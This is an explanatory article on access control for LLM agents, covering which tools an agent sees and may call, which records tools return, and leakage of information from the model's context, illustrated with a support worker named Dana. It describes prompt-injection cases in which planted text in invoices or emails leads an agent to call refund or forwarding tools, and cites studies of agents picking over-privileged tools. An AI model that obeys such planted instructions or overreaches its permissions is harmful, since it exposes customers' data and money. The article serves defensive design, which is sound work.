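# Three layers of access control for LLM agents: which tools they can call, which records they can reach, and what happens to information already in the model's context

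## How an assistant reaches data and where access can be restricted

An AI agent, or assistant, is a language model that runs in a loop, so it can call tools, read what they return, and call more tools before it answers. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a program that sends email. Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may use which resources, and under what conditions. Its basic concepts date from the 1970s and 1980s.

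These concepts are harder to apply to agents than to conventional software, where programmers fix in advance which function calls which and keep the program's logic apart from untrusted data. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent instead decides what to do while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with retrieved information. The number of things an agent can do has also grown quickly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that assistants use to discover and call tools.

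Suppose Dana, a support worker, is responsible for 400 of her firm's 10,000 customers. She asks the firm's assistant to draft an email to one customer about an invoice. The firm has twelve tools, including `search_customers`, `read_invoice`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Her request requires at most two of these, because she will send the email herself, and only one customer's records. But the assistant may have access to far more, because applications often connect to a database through a service account, a credential that belongs to the application and commonly has wider access than any one of its users. With such an account, the assistant can reach the records of all 10,000 customers, regardless of who is using it.

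### The agent loop

The developer guides *How tool use works* (Anthropic) and *Function calling* (OpenAI) describe essentially the same sequence, which runs as follows in Dana's case.

1. The firm's application sends the model a request. The request contains the firm's instructions, Dana's message and a definition of each tool on offer: its name, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments it takes.
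2. The model produces a structured call in place of a reply. Here the call consists of the name `search_customers` and one argument, the customer's name.
3. Other software runs the call. Usually this is the firm's own application, which queries the customer database.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model: the original messages, the model's call and the result.
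5. The model continues from this longer text, either with another call (`read_invoice`, say) or with the finished draft, which ends the loop.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own," so ordinary code holds the request between steps 2 and 3 and can block it. But the firm does not always control that code. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and in most cases the result reaches the model before the firm's application receives anything. The firm can choose whether to enable such a tool, but a check in its own code would come too late to stop an individual call.

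Tool definitions are text that the model reads. OpenAI's platform inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the conversation, where they use up part of the model's limited capacity for text. Text also accumulates, because the application resends the conversation on every round. An invoice that arrived in the second round is still there in the ninth unless someone has written code to remove it. All the text that a model reads before producing its next output is usually called the model context.

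### Three places for a restriction

The loop offers three natural places to intervene, and at each of them the designer of the system has a different question to settle.

| Layer | Place on the loop | Question | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The list in step 1, and the gap between steps 2 and 3 | May this caller use this tool? | Leave `issue_refund` off the list, or refuse calls to it |
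| Records | Step 3, in the tool or the database behind it | Which records may the tool return or change for this caller? | `search_customers` finds only Dana's 400 customers |
| Context | Step 4 onwards | Where may the text go, now that the model has read it? | One customer's balance stays out of an email to another |

Tool access can be restricted in two ways. Limiting tool visibility means controlling which tool names and descriptions the model receives, and MCP lets a server vary that list with the caller's authorization. In a call-time check, code decides whether to allow a call when it arrives. An application may list a tool that a particular user has no right to use, so Zhou and Zhang treat a tool's availability and the authorization to use it as separate matters.

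Neither form restricts which records a tool can reach. Dana may use `search_customers`, so a call-time check correctly allows her call. Data-level scoping limits the records or fields that a permitted tool can return or change for a given caller, so it determines whether Dana's search covers 400 customers or 10,000.

Scoping of this kind works only if the tool has reliable information about who the caller is. OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. For example, the model doesn't need to give a refund function an order number if code supplies the number from an earlier menu choice. OpenAI recommends this to take work off the model, and it also protects the caller's identity. A mistaken or manipulated model could write a colleague's staff number into a call instead of Dana's, but not if code attaches the number from her login session.

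The context layer concerns what happens after both of these checks have succeeded. Suppose the search returns two customers with similar names, both among Dana's 400. Dana may see both records, but neither customer may see the other's. The assistant now has both records in its context, so the draft email could quote the wrong customer's balance even though every tool call and every record was within Dana's rights. This is context leakage, in which information in the model's context reaches, in any form, a recipient who is not permitted to have it. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so permission to access a document need not include permission to send it. Text from the context can also leave in the arguments of a later tool call or in a message to another agent.

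The words "in any form" matter because information can leak without being copied. The second customer's record might, for instance, lead the model to offer the first one a discount. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Such influence is much harder to detect than a leaked account number.

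### Security concepts behind the three layers

Most of the vocabulary comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever is making a request, and authorizing means granting a principal access to certain information. Dana's login authenticates her. The firm's rule that she handles 400 particular customers authorizes her to access their information, and logging in does not extend that access to other customers.

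When a user reaches data through an assistant, there are more principals to keep track of. Surapani and colleagues, who review 89 sources on the subject, count five layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it delegates to, and the tools. They do not treat the model's choice of a tool as an authorization decision. In their phrase, "the model proposes", and separate software must establish who is behind the proposal and whether that person is allowed to have it carried out. They assume that language models are unreliable judges of authority, though not necessarily malicious.

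Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Dana's job requires access to the records of 400 customers, but this email requires the records of only one, so the principle could support either limit. People disagree about which one should apply to the assistant.

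The permissions a job requires depend on the method, which an agent chooses for itself. Zhou and Zhang therefore define the problem in terms of plans. Let G be the permissions that the user has granted and A(π) the permissions that a plan π needs. The agent should look for a plan that does the task adequately and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the user has already granted every permission the plan needs. One plan for Dana's email reads a single invoice. Another exports the firm's whole billing table and picks out the right row. The export plan may need every one of its permissions, so a tool that trims permissions to fit a given plan would approve them all, even though the email does not require them. The formula does not choose between two plans that both fit within G, so Zhou and Zhang would have the planner also compare how much access and disclosure each one involves.

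Complete mediation, the other principle, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. This last point is hard to apply to agents because their context keeps data from earlier queries. If the firm moves a customer from Dana to a colleague in the middle of a long session, the next database query can correctly fail, but the model can go on using the customer's record in its context without another query. According to Zhou and Zhang, revoking access to a source can block future reads, but information that the workflow has already stored needs its own controls, and information that a recipient already has cannot be recalled.

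Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this difficulty in 1975. They used the phrase "putting strings on information" for controlling how information is used after its release. In their example, a person gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They reported that few computer systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete. Their glossary defines a related term, confinement, as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A firm wants much the same from an assistant that reads customer records.

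The last concept comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short memoir that tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers had given a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing data were lost.

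Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. A confused deputy is therefore a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. The engineers then let the program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and the compiler would write there using only the user's authority.

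An assistant on a service account is in much the same position as the compiler. If Dana asks about a colleague's customer, the database receives a credential that is valid for all 10,000 and returns the record, even though nobody has attacked the system. Surapani and colleagues list three ways agents make this problem worse than it was in operating systems. The component that selects the action is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Authority is spread over people, companies, agents and services. And an improper request can arrive as text inside a document or email that the model reads during legitimate work, a technique called prompt injection. In their example, a user authorizes an agent only to summarize invoices from an inbox, but one message contains a request to forward data or make a payment, and the service at the end of the chain carries it out because the credential is valid.

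### Other divisions

The division into tools, records and context is one of several. Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: the inventory of tools the model can see, the invocation of a tool at a given step, the arguments of the call, the data returned to the model, and the delegation of authority to sub-agents. Inventory corresponds to tool visibility, and a call-time check covers both invocation and arguments. Their data level overlaps with data-level scoping and also includes redacting sensitive fields before the model receives them. The three-part scheme has no separate layer for delegation and treats a sub-agent as another caller and another possible recipient. This simplification fits least well where agents pass work along a chain and each one summarizes the task for the next.

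Zhou and Zhang group mechanisms by function rather than by their place in the loop. Their four families are policy specification and derivation, identity and delegation, enforcement of rules on actions and resources, and information-flow control, which follows data after access, often using labels. Roughly speaking, policies and identities provide the information needed for checks at any layer. Enforcement on actions and resources covers both tools and records, and information-flow control belongs to the context layer.

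### Four positions

Most people would accept some restriction at every layer, but they disagree about which layer to rely on most. Some hold that the surest protection is to limit the tools the assistant can see and call, since it cannot misuse a function it cannot run. Others place the decisive limit on records, because whether a support worker's search tool is harmless or dangerous depends on whose data it returns. Advocates of control over the context reply that permitted tools and permitted records can still combine into a forbidden disclosure, so restrictions have to keep applying to the information after the model has read it. A fourth view is that a capable model with broad access can judge for itself what to withhold, with an output filter that catches its mistakes by blocking or editing its text before delivery.

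## The case for limiting which tools the assistant sees and can call

The simplest argument for restricting tools is that the protection does not depend on how the model behaves. If the firm's software will not run `issue_refund` for Dana's assistant, the call fails whether the model misread her request or followed an instruction that someone hid in an invoice. Noyan similarly argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that a credential absent from the agent's context "cannot be misused regardless of the agent's reasoning or evasion sophistication."

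Training and careful instructions only make a bad tool call less likely, and an attacker can try to make it more likely again. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose only task is to summarize an email. The agent does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting email. If it has them while it reads an attacker's message, the only defence is the model's refusal to misuse them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), in its guidance to customers, lists relying on the agent's judgment without an independent check as an anti-pattern.

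Models also overreach when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in more than 30% of cases. The potential harm depends on the tool. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* points out that a plain count of successful attacks treats a compromised agent that writes an incorrect draft the same as one that alters customer records. A firm can therefore remove much of the danger by restricting the few tools that can do the most damage.

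Tool rules are also few and easy to audit. With twelve tools and four job roles, the firm's complete policy has 48 yes-or-no entries. A manager can read all of them, and they change only when the firm adds a tool or a role. A policy on records would connect each employee to some of the 10,000 customers, and it would change every time a customer moved. Iyer and Babu add that a reviewer can inspect the conditions attached to each tool without running the agent, whereas nobody can list everything a model might do.

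This advantage depends on each tool having a narrow purpose. The coding agent in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has only four tools, but one of them runs shell commands, so a reviewer who reads the list of tool names learns very little about what the agent can do.

A shorter list may also help the model choose correctly. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers of agent products and found that eight had limited which tools their agents could access and how. A common method was to define each tool's purpose tightly, so the agent had fewer ambiguous options. Iyer and Babu say earlier work on filtering tool lists improved reliability and lowered cost. In their own benchmark, showing the agent all of the roughly 100 tools used about 22 times as much text per task as showing it a filtered list. But the benchmark can't show whether filtering improved the agent's choices, because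 its scripted agent completed every task even with the full list.

### Filtering the list and checking the call

Filtering the list of tools and checking each call protect against different things. Filtering removes a tool's definition from the text the model reads, but the model can still call the tool by guessing its name or copying it from a document. If nothing checks the call, the hidden tool will run. Checking calls without filtering the list is safer than filtering alone, but it is wasteful because the model may build a plan around `issue_refund` and have the call refused only at the end. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, describes a common gap in which frameworks by default limit the tools an agent has but do not authorize individual calls.

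In the revision of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets the rules for `tools/list`, the request an assistant's software sends to ask a server which tools it offers. The server may vary its answer with the authorization presented on the request, for instance by returning only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. It must not vary the answer by connection, or as a side effect of other requests on that connection. Dana's list can therefore differ from her supervisor's, but an earlier tool call by her assistant on the same connection must not add tools to it.

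Earlier versions did allow lists to grow in this way. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, describes a database server that listed `query` and `list_tables` only after a call to `connect_database`. Such a server must now list all three tools from the start. A call to `query` fails unless it includes a valid identifier returned by `connect_database`, so the server checks the call instead of hiding the tool.

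Alexander's reasons were mostly practical. Session length varied between clients, and ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. A client could not safely reuse a tool list from one session in the next, so an assistant with many sub-agents had to fetch every server's list again for each of them. A server may still vary its list by credentials, because the client sends them with every request. However, an MCP server can't shorten the list during a task by keeping track of what the assistant has already done. The client has to either trim the list itself or send later requests with a credential that has narrower permissions.

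To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments. If no tool has that name, the server returns error −32602, "Unknown tool". The specification also requires servers to implement access controls, validate tool inputs, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, but its tools page does not name an error for a tool that exists but that this caller may not use. A server could respond to `issue_refund` as if the tool did not exist, which would hide it from Dana's assistant, or it could return an ordinary tool error with an explanation. Clients should pass tool errors on to the model so that it can correct itself, but they may choose whether to pass on protocol errors such as "Unknown tool". An explanation is therefore more likely to help the assistant finish its task another way, but it also confirms that the tool exists.

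The tool list and the check on each call can share one rule. OpenFGA, a system for storing and checking permissions, recommends that developers define a relation named `can_call` between users and tools. The MCP server checks this relation when it builds the list and again on each call, so the client sees only the tools it could invoke. The list and the check agree when the server produces the list, but they can differ later if another program keeps a copy.

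### Cached lists and the wrong user

MCP encourages clients to cache the tool list, because fetching it repeatedly is wasteful. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the new revision requires every `tools/list` result to carry two caching fields. `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` controls who may receive a stored copy. A "private" list is reusable only within the same authorization context, so a different access token needs a different cache. Any client, shared gateway or proxy may store a "public" list and serve it to any user.

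The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) specifies that a request's method and parameters identify its cached response. Dana and her supervisor both send `tools/list` with the same parameters, so only `cacheScope` prevents a cache from giving one of them the other's tool list.

Suppose the firm's staff reach the server through a shared gateway. At 9:00 the supervisor's assistant requests the tool list, and the server returns all twelve tools, wrongly marked "public" and fresh for five minutes. When Dana's assistant requests the list at 9:02, the gateway returns the stored copy without contacting the server, and her assistant reads the definition of `issue_refund`. The specification allows this, and warns that clients may share a "public" result even when it came from an authenticated request. If Dana's assistant had asked first, the supervisor's assistant would have received her shorter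 list, which lacks the refund tool.

The damage depends on whether the server checks each call. If it does, Dana's assistant sees some tool names and descriptions and may make a call that fails. If the filtered list is the server's only access control, her assistant can now use the refund tool. The specification forbids servers from relying on `cacheScope` alone to prevent unauthorized access.

The mistake is easy to make because most servers offer everyone the same fixed set of tools, for which "public" is the right value, and a developer who later filters the list by user has to remember to change it. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the field, made it compulsory because older servers had no safe default, but a comment in the proposal's own code gives "public" as the default when the field is absent. The official libraries are more cautious. According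 to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page for Python and *Caching* page for PHP, they default to "private" with a lifetime of zero, which prevents reuse until a developer chooses otherwise.

A correctly marked list can also be out of date. If the firm withdraws the supervisor's right to issue refunds at 9:01, her assistant may still see the refund tool until 9:05 unless the server sends notice that the list has changed. The call-time check also blocks refunds during that interval, provided it uses her current permissions.

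### Narrowing by task and by step

So far the restrictions depend only on who is asking, not on the task. Dana's supervisor is allowed to issue refunds, but an assistant drafting an email for the supervisor doesn't need to. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MCP recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when a task needs them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) observes that most research on the subject puts the enforcement in code outside the model.

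Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, state the condition that any such narrowing should meet:

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

Here u is the user's request, a is the application, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The software derives a short-lived certificate from the user's authenticated message, ignoring attachments and tool results. It filters the tool list and checks every call against that certificate, so a call to a hidden tool fails. Because of the inequality, a misread request can't give the assistant more authority than the application had, although the certificate may be broader than what the user asked for.

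#### Rules on calls and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a set of rules. Each names a tool, allows or forbids it, and may set conditions on the arguments. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules, applies the prohibitions first, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from a particular sender. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of the user's recent messages, to be posted to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that user. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows `send_email`, so the call fails,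 and the agent goes on to post the summary.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes each later change, so an attacker who can influence that model could use it to loosen the policy. To prevent this, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows no calls that the current one forbids, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it requires approval. Because there are far too many possible call arguments to try one by one, Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied.

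Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle banking, travel, Slack and office work. Shi and colleagues assumed a user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the result does not depend on the user catching bad requests. *Authority Is Not a String* takes a stricter approach for coding agents, in which the host caps the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output.

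#### Permissions calculated from a plan

Progent has a model choose the permissions, whereas *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account at another service without learning the password. An OAuth scope is a named permission that covers a set of operations, such as reading calendar events. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope calculates the minimal set of scopes that permits every call in the plan.

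Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always achieve this. Suppose either scope A or scope B would permit one call, and only B would permit another. Separate choices might produce both A and B, when B alone is enough. The problem is common in practice: in Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations have more than one possible route to authorization. MiniScope therefore solves an optimization problem:

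minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that the chosen scopes permit every planned call

The variable x(v) is 1 if the solution includes scope v and 0 otherwise, and each scope's weight depends on how many operations it permits. There may be more than one best solution, a possibility that MiniScope does not discuss, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. Two sets of scopes could tie without either containing the other, and the principle of least privilege would not determine which to grant.

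If the plan needs anything new, the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or always. MiniScope holds the user's credentials and attaches them only to calls that pass its check. The check therefore stops an agent that submits a harmless plan and then attempts something else, and the agent has no credential for contacting the service directly. Zhu and colleagues used the same solver to identify six real connectors, the links between assistants and outside services, that held more privilege than they needed.

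A permission granted for a session can outlast its purpose. If Dana's supervisor allows refunds for one case in the morning, the assistant may still be able to issue them in the afternoon. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorization at a given moment from least privilege over the whole life of a task.

#### Filtering at each step

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, reconsider the available tools at every round of the agent loop. Before deployment, their software builds an inventory from the agent's code and runs the agent to confirm what each tool really does. It also labels each tool. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something outside the agent are high-risk. While the agent runs, the model proposes calls, and the proposal determines which tools are available:

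| The model proposes | Tools available at this step |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk tools | Just the ones proposed |
| A mixture | All low-risk tools, while the high-risk calls wait for a later step |

This filter alone won't stop a harmful proposal. If planted text leads the model to propose `issue_refund` by itself, the table makes `issue_refund` available. A second language model must then approve the call. It sees only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. But the summary draws on tool results, so an attacker's text might still influence it. Betser and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they kept the filter but removed the summary, the second model or both.

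Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, determines which tools are visible before the model proposes anything. They regard the visible tools as a form of authority. A fixed list gives the agent standing authority over every tool it might need, while recalculating the list at each step makes that authority temporary. Each tool has a contract listing the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its level of risk. Risky tools also require authorization facts. For example, `send_email` stays hidden until the state includes `recipient_confirmed`.

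The software searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest total score that leads from the current state to the goal. Each tool scores 1 plus λ times its risk, where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. With the default λ = 2, one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses a route of up to eight low-risk steps over it. Only the next tools on the chosen route can become visible, and a risky one must also have its authorization facts in place. If a fact is missing, the software shows a tool that can establish it, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can do so, the software requests outside help and keeps the risky tool hidden.

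The weak point is the source of those facts. If the text of an email could set `recipient_confirmed`, an attacker could pass the check by sending an email. Iyer and Babu tested this on their own benchmark, using a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction whenever the tool is visible. None of 240 attacks succeeded when only trusted steps could set authorization facts, but a quarter succeeded when the attacker could forge them. They assume that the platform refuses calls to any tool outside the visible set, so their results do not separate the effect of hiding a tool from the effect of refusing the call.

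### Dana's request under these rules

Suppose the firm permits three of its twelve tools for drafting tasks: `search_customers`, `read_invoice` and `read_template`, which fetches standard wording. Dana's email needs at most two of them, but the firm has written the policy for drafting in general. Each tool has one rule. In the manner of Progent, the rule for searches might be:

```
ALLOW search_customers
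    WHEN max_results is 5 or less
    OTHERWISE tell the model: "Narrow the search and try again."
```

The condition prevents the assistant from fetching the whole customer base in one call. The other nine tools have no rule, so the application leaves them off the list and the model has only three to choose from. Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to call `issue_refund`. The model has not seen the tool's definition, but it has read the name and produces the call. The check finds no rule that allows `issue_refund` and refuses the call. It would also refuse if Dana's assistant had learned of the tool from a list shared by mistake.

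The policy allows `read_invoice` but doesn't limit whose invoices the tool can read. If the tool uses a service account, a request for an invoice of a colleague's customer passes the check, just as a request for one of Dana's does. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes the same limitation in OAuth, where a scope is tied to a type of operation and not to the particular thing it acts on. MiniScope offers no guarantee against an attack that repeats a permitted call with different arguments, and Iyer and Babu likewise exclude bad arguments to an authorized tool. The usual risk labels don't address disclosure, which is the danger in Dana's case, because AgenTRIM and risk-aware gating grade a tool mainly by what it can change and so class reading as low-risk.

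Progent's conditions on arguments could partly solve this, since a rule can require a value to be on a given list. The firm could list Dana's 400 customer numbers in the policy, but it would then have to update that list as well as its assignment records whenever a customer was reassigned. And if `read_invoice` takes an invoice number, the check would also need a way to match each invoice to its customer. That information is in the billing database, which the assistant reaches only after the call passes the check.

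## The case for limiting which records each tool can return

A check inside the billing database avoids this problem because the database already records which customer each invoice belongs to and which support worker is responsible for that customer. When the firm moves a customer from Dana to a colleague, it updates one assignment, and the check uses the new assignment from the next query on.

The database also applies the same condition whether the assistant understood Dana, misread her or obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate between an assistant and a document store that never reads the text of the request, so no wording can change its decision. Models that have to apply such rules themselves still make mistakes. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested four models on writing database queries for users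 who could see only certain rows. The violation rate was 2.15% for GPT-5, 2.82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25.97% for GPT-4o-mini and 50.34% for DeepSeek-Coder. Newer models may do better, but at thousands of queries a day, even a much lower rate would regularly expose records.

A model can't quote, summarize or forward a record it never received. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, assume that a model may leak anything in its context, and conclude that users' data must be separated before the application builds that context. Published tests offer some support. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting systems that retrieve documents for a model. Attackers who adapted to the defence recovered protected information in 38% of the papers that measured copying in the model's answers, but in only 4% of those that measured blocked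 access. Most of the 118 papers did not test adaptive attackers, so the 4% may partly reflect how few papers tested them.

### Row-level security

Row-level security is a database feature that attaches a condition to a table and applies it to every ordinary query. In Dana's firm, the `customers` table might have a column for the responsible support worker, and the `invoices` table a column for the customer. Using the syntax in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the firm could write:

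```
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_customers ON invoices
    USING (customer_id IN
           (SELECT id FROM customers
            WHERE support_worker = current_user));
```

A tool that looks for overdue invoices sends a query with no mention of Dana:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE status = 'overdue';
```

If Dana is the current user, the database returns what it would have returned for this longer query:

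```
SELECT * FROM invoices
WHERE customer_id IN
      (SELECT id FROM customers
       WHERE support_worker = 'dana')
  AND status = 'overdue';
```

The policy above filters the records, so the programmer who wrote the tool didn't have to write a filter. Without such a policy, every tool needs the right condition for every table it reads, and a tool that is missing one returns extra records without raising an error. The policy also covers changes, so Dana's assistant can't add or alter an invoice for a colleague's customer. If the firm enables row security on a table but writes no policy, ordinary users see no rows.

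Superusers always bypass the policy and a table's owner normally does, so an assistant that connects as the owner can still read the invoices of all 10,000 customers. The policy also protects only the table it names, so each table that holds customer data needs its own condition. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) audited a property-management database that many hotels share. In one link between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to a record belonging to a different hotel. A query that filtered the first table correctly and then joined it to the second would have returned the names and telephone numbers of other hotels' guests.

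A policy that reads a second table can also rely on outdated information. In an example from the PostgreSQL documentation, an administrator lowers a user's clearance and writes a new secret in the same transaction. A query already in progress can check the old clearance and return the new secret. The firm could face the same small risk when it reassigns a customer and edits that customer's invoice at the same time.

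Speed depends on how the developer writes the filter. For a user with access to three hotels, Baig and colleagues measured a median of 5.8 seconds with one form of the filter and 0.1 seconds with an equivalent one. The second was faster because it let the database look up each hotel directly in its index.

Row-level security hides rows without notice, which can mislead the assistant. If Dana asks how much the firm's customers owe in total, the tool adds up only the invoices of her 400 customers, and the model may present the sum as the firm's total. PostgreSQL has a setting, meant for backups, that makes a query fail instead of returning a filtered result. A simpler remedy for an assistant is to label the tool's output as covering only the caller's customers.

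### Limits on fields

Dana needs the amount and due date of an invoice, but probably not the customer's bank details. Databases can limit columns as well as rows:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, amount, status, due_date)
    ON invoices TO support;
```

If the support staff have no other right to read the table, the earlier `SELECT *` fails with a permission error because it selects every column. The tool's query has to name the columns it reads.

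The tool's own code can apply the same kind of limit. In AWS's *Implement effective data authorization mechanisms to secure your data*, a medical practice lets receptionists see patients' personal details and doctors see medical records too. A receptionist tells the assistant that he is a doctor and asks for the medical details of patient 1234. The model may call the tool as if this were true. But the application sends his login details to the tool by a separate route that the model cannot read or alter, so the tool returns only the parts of the record that a receptionist may see.

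Which fields a tool should return depends on the job. Baig and colleagues mask guests' phone numbers and email addresses and reduce dates of birth to a year, but they leave names visible because a front desk needs them. Their software identifies sensitive fields by column name, so it masks a hotel switchboard's number if the column is called `phone`. A rule like this can also miss a bank account number that someone typed into a notes field.

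### Relationship-based permissions

Row and column rules apply within one database, but a firm's invoices, contracts and letters are often in several systems. Relationship-based access control keeps permissions in a separate service that all of those systems can check. The best-known design is Google's, described in *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019). According to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, Google uses it for Drive, YouTube, Calendar and most of its other products.

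The service stores short facts, each of which links a user to an object or one object to another. For Dana's firm, two of them might be "Dana is assigned to customer 17" and "customer 17 is the customer on invoice 8841". A model then defines which facts give access. In OpenFGA's notation it could look like this:

```
type user

type customer
  relations
    define assigned: [user]

type invoice
  relations
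    define customer: [customer]
    define can_view: assigned from customer
```

To decide whether Dana may view invoice 8841, the service finds the invoice's customer and checks whether she is assigned to that customer, so nobody has to grant access to each invoice separately. The service can also list every invoice that Dana may view, which is useful for search.

When the firm deletes the fact that links Dana to customer 17, she loses access to all of that customer's invoices at once, and to contracts and letters too if their rules use the same fact. A mistaken change can affect just as many records. In the document model in OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, anyone who may view a top-level folder may view everything in the folders beneath it, so one careless grant on that folder can let an assistant reach all of its contents.

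### Calls made with the user's identity

All of these rules depend on who is asking. In the row policy, `current_user` means Dana only if the query runs under her identity. If the assistant uses a service account, the database applies the rules for that account, and the assistant is a confused deputy again.

Alternatively, the assistant can call each service on the user's behalf, with a credential that identifies the user. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines token exchange, a standard way to obtain such a credential. A token here is a piece of data, typically signed, that a service accepts as evidence of identity and authority. In Dana's case, the exchange could work as follows.

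1. Dana logs in. The firm's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives the assistant's application an access token that identifies her.
2. The model calls `read_invoice`. The application forwards the call to the tool server and attaches Dana's token, which never enters the model's context.
3. The tool server sends Dana's token to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use at the billing service. It also proves its own identity, since otherwise anyone who stole Dana's token could exchange it for others. It may add a second token that identifies the assistant.
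4. The authorization server validates the tokens and applies its policy for the billing service. Dana's token may contain a `may_act` field that names who is allowed to act for her. If everything is in order, the server issues the new token. The one in the standard's example lasts 60 seconds.
5. The tool server calls the billing service with the new token. The service reads Dana's identity from it and runs the query as Dana, so the row policy applies to her.

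The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it identifies only Dana, so the billing service can't distinguish the assistant from her. With delegation, it also has an `act` field that identifies the assistant, so the firm can log which of them made a request or give the assistant fewer rights than Dana has. If the assistant passes work to a sub-agent, the token can record the whole chain, but the service must base its decision only on the user and the agent making the request.

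OAuth scopes limit types of operation, not which records a tool can reach. Token exchange avoids this problem because the billing service uses Dana's identity to look up her customers. However, the standard creates no lasting link between Dana's original token and the one for the billing service, so cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second. Giving the second token a short lifetime limits the damage. Practice also varies between systems. In an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to represent someone acting for a user across different kinds of token.

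Programs usually keep database connections open and reuse them. If a connection retains the last user's identity, the next caller will see that user's customers, even if every query is correct. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for each request. Opening a connection over their remote link took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, and they now think that resetting the identity on a reused connection is worth reconsidering.

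#### Choices left to the model

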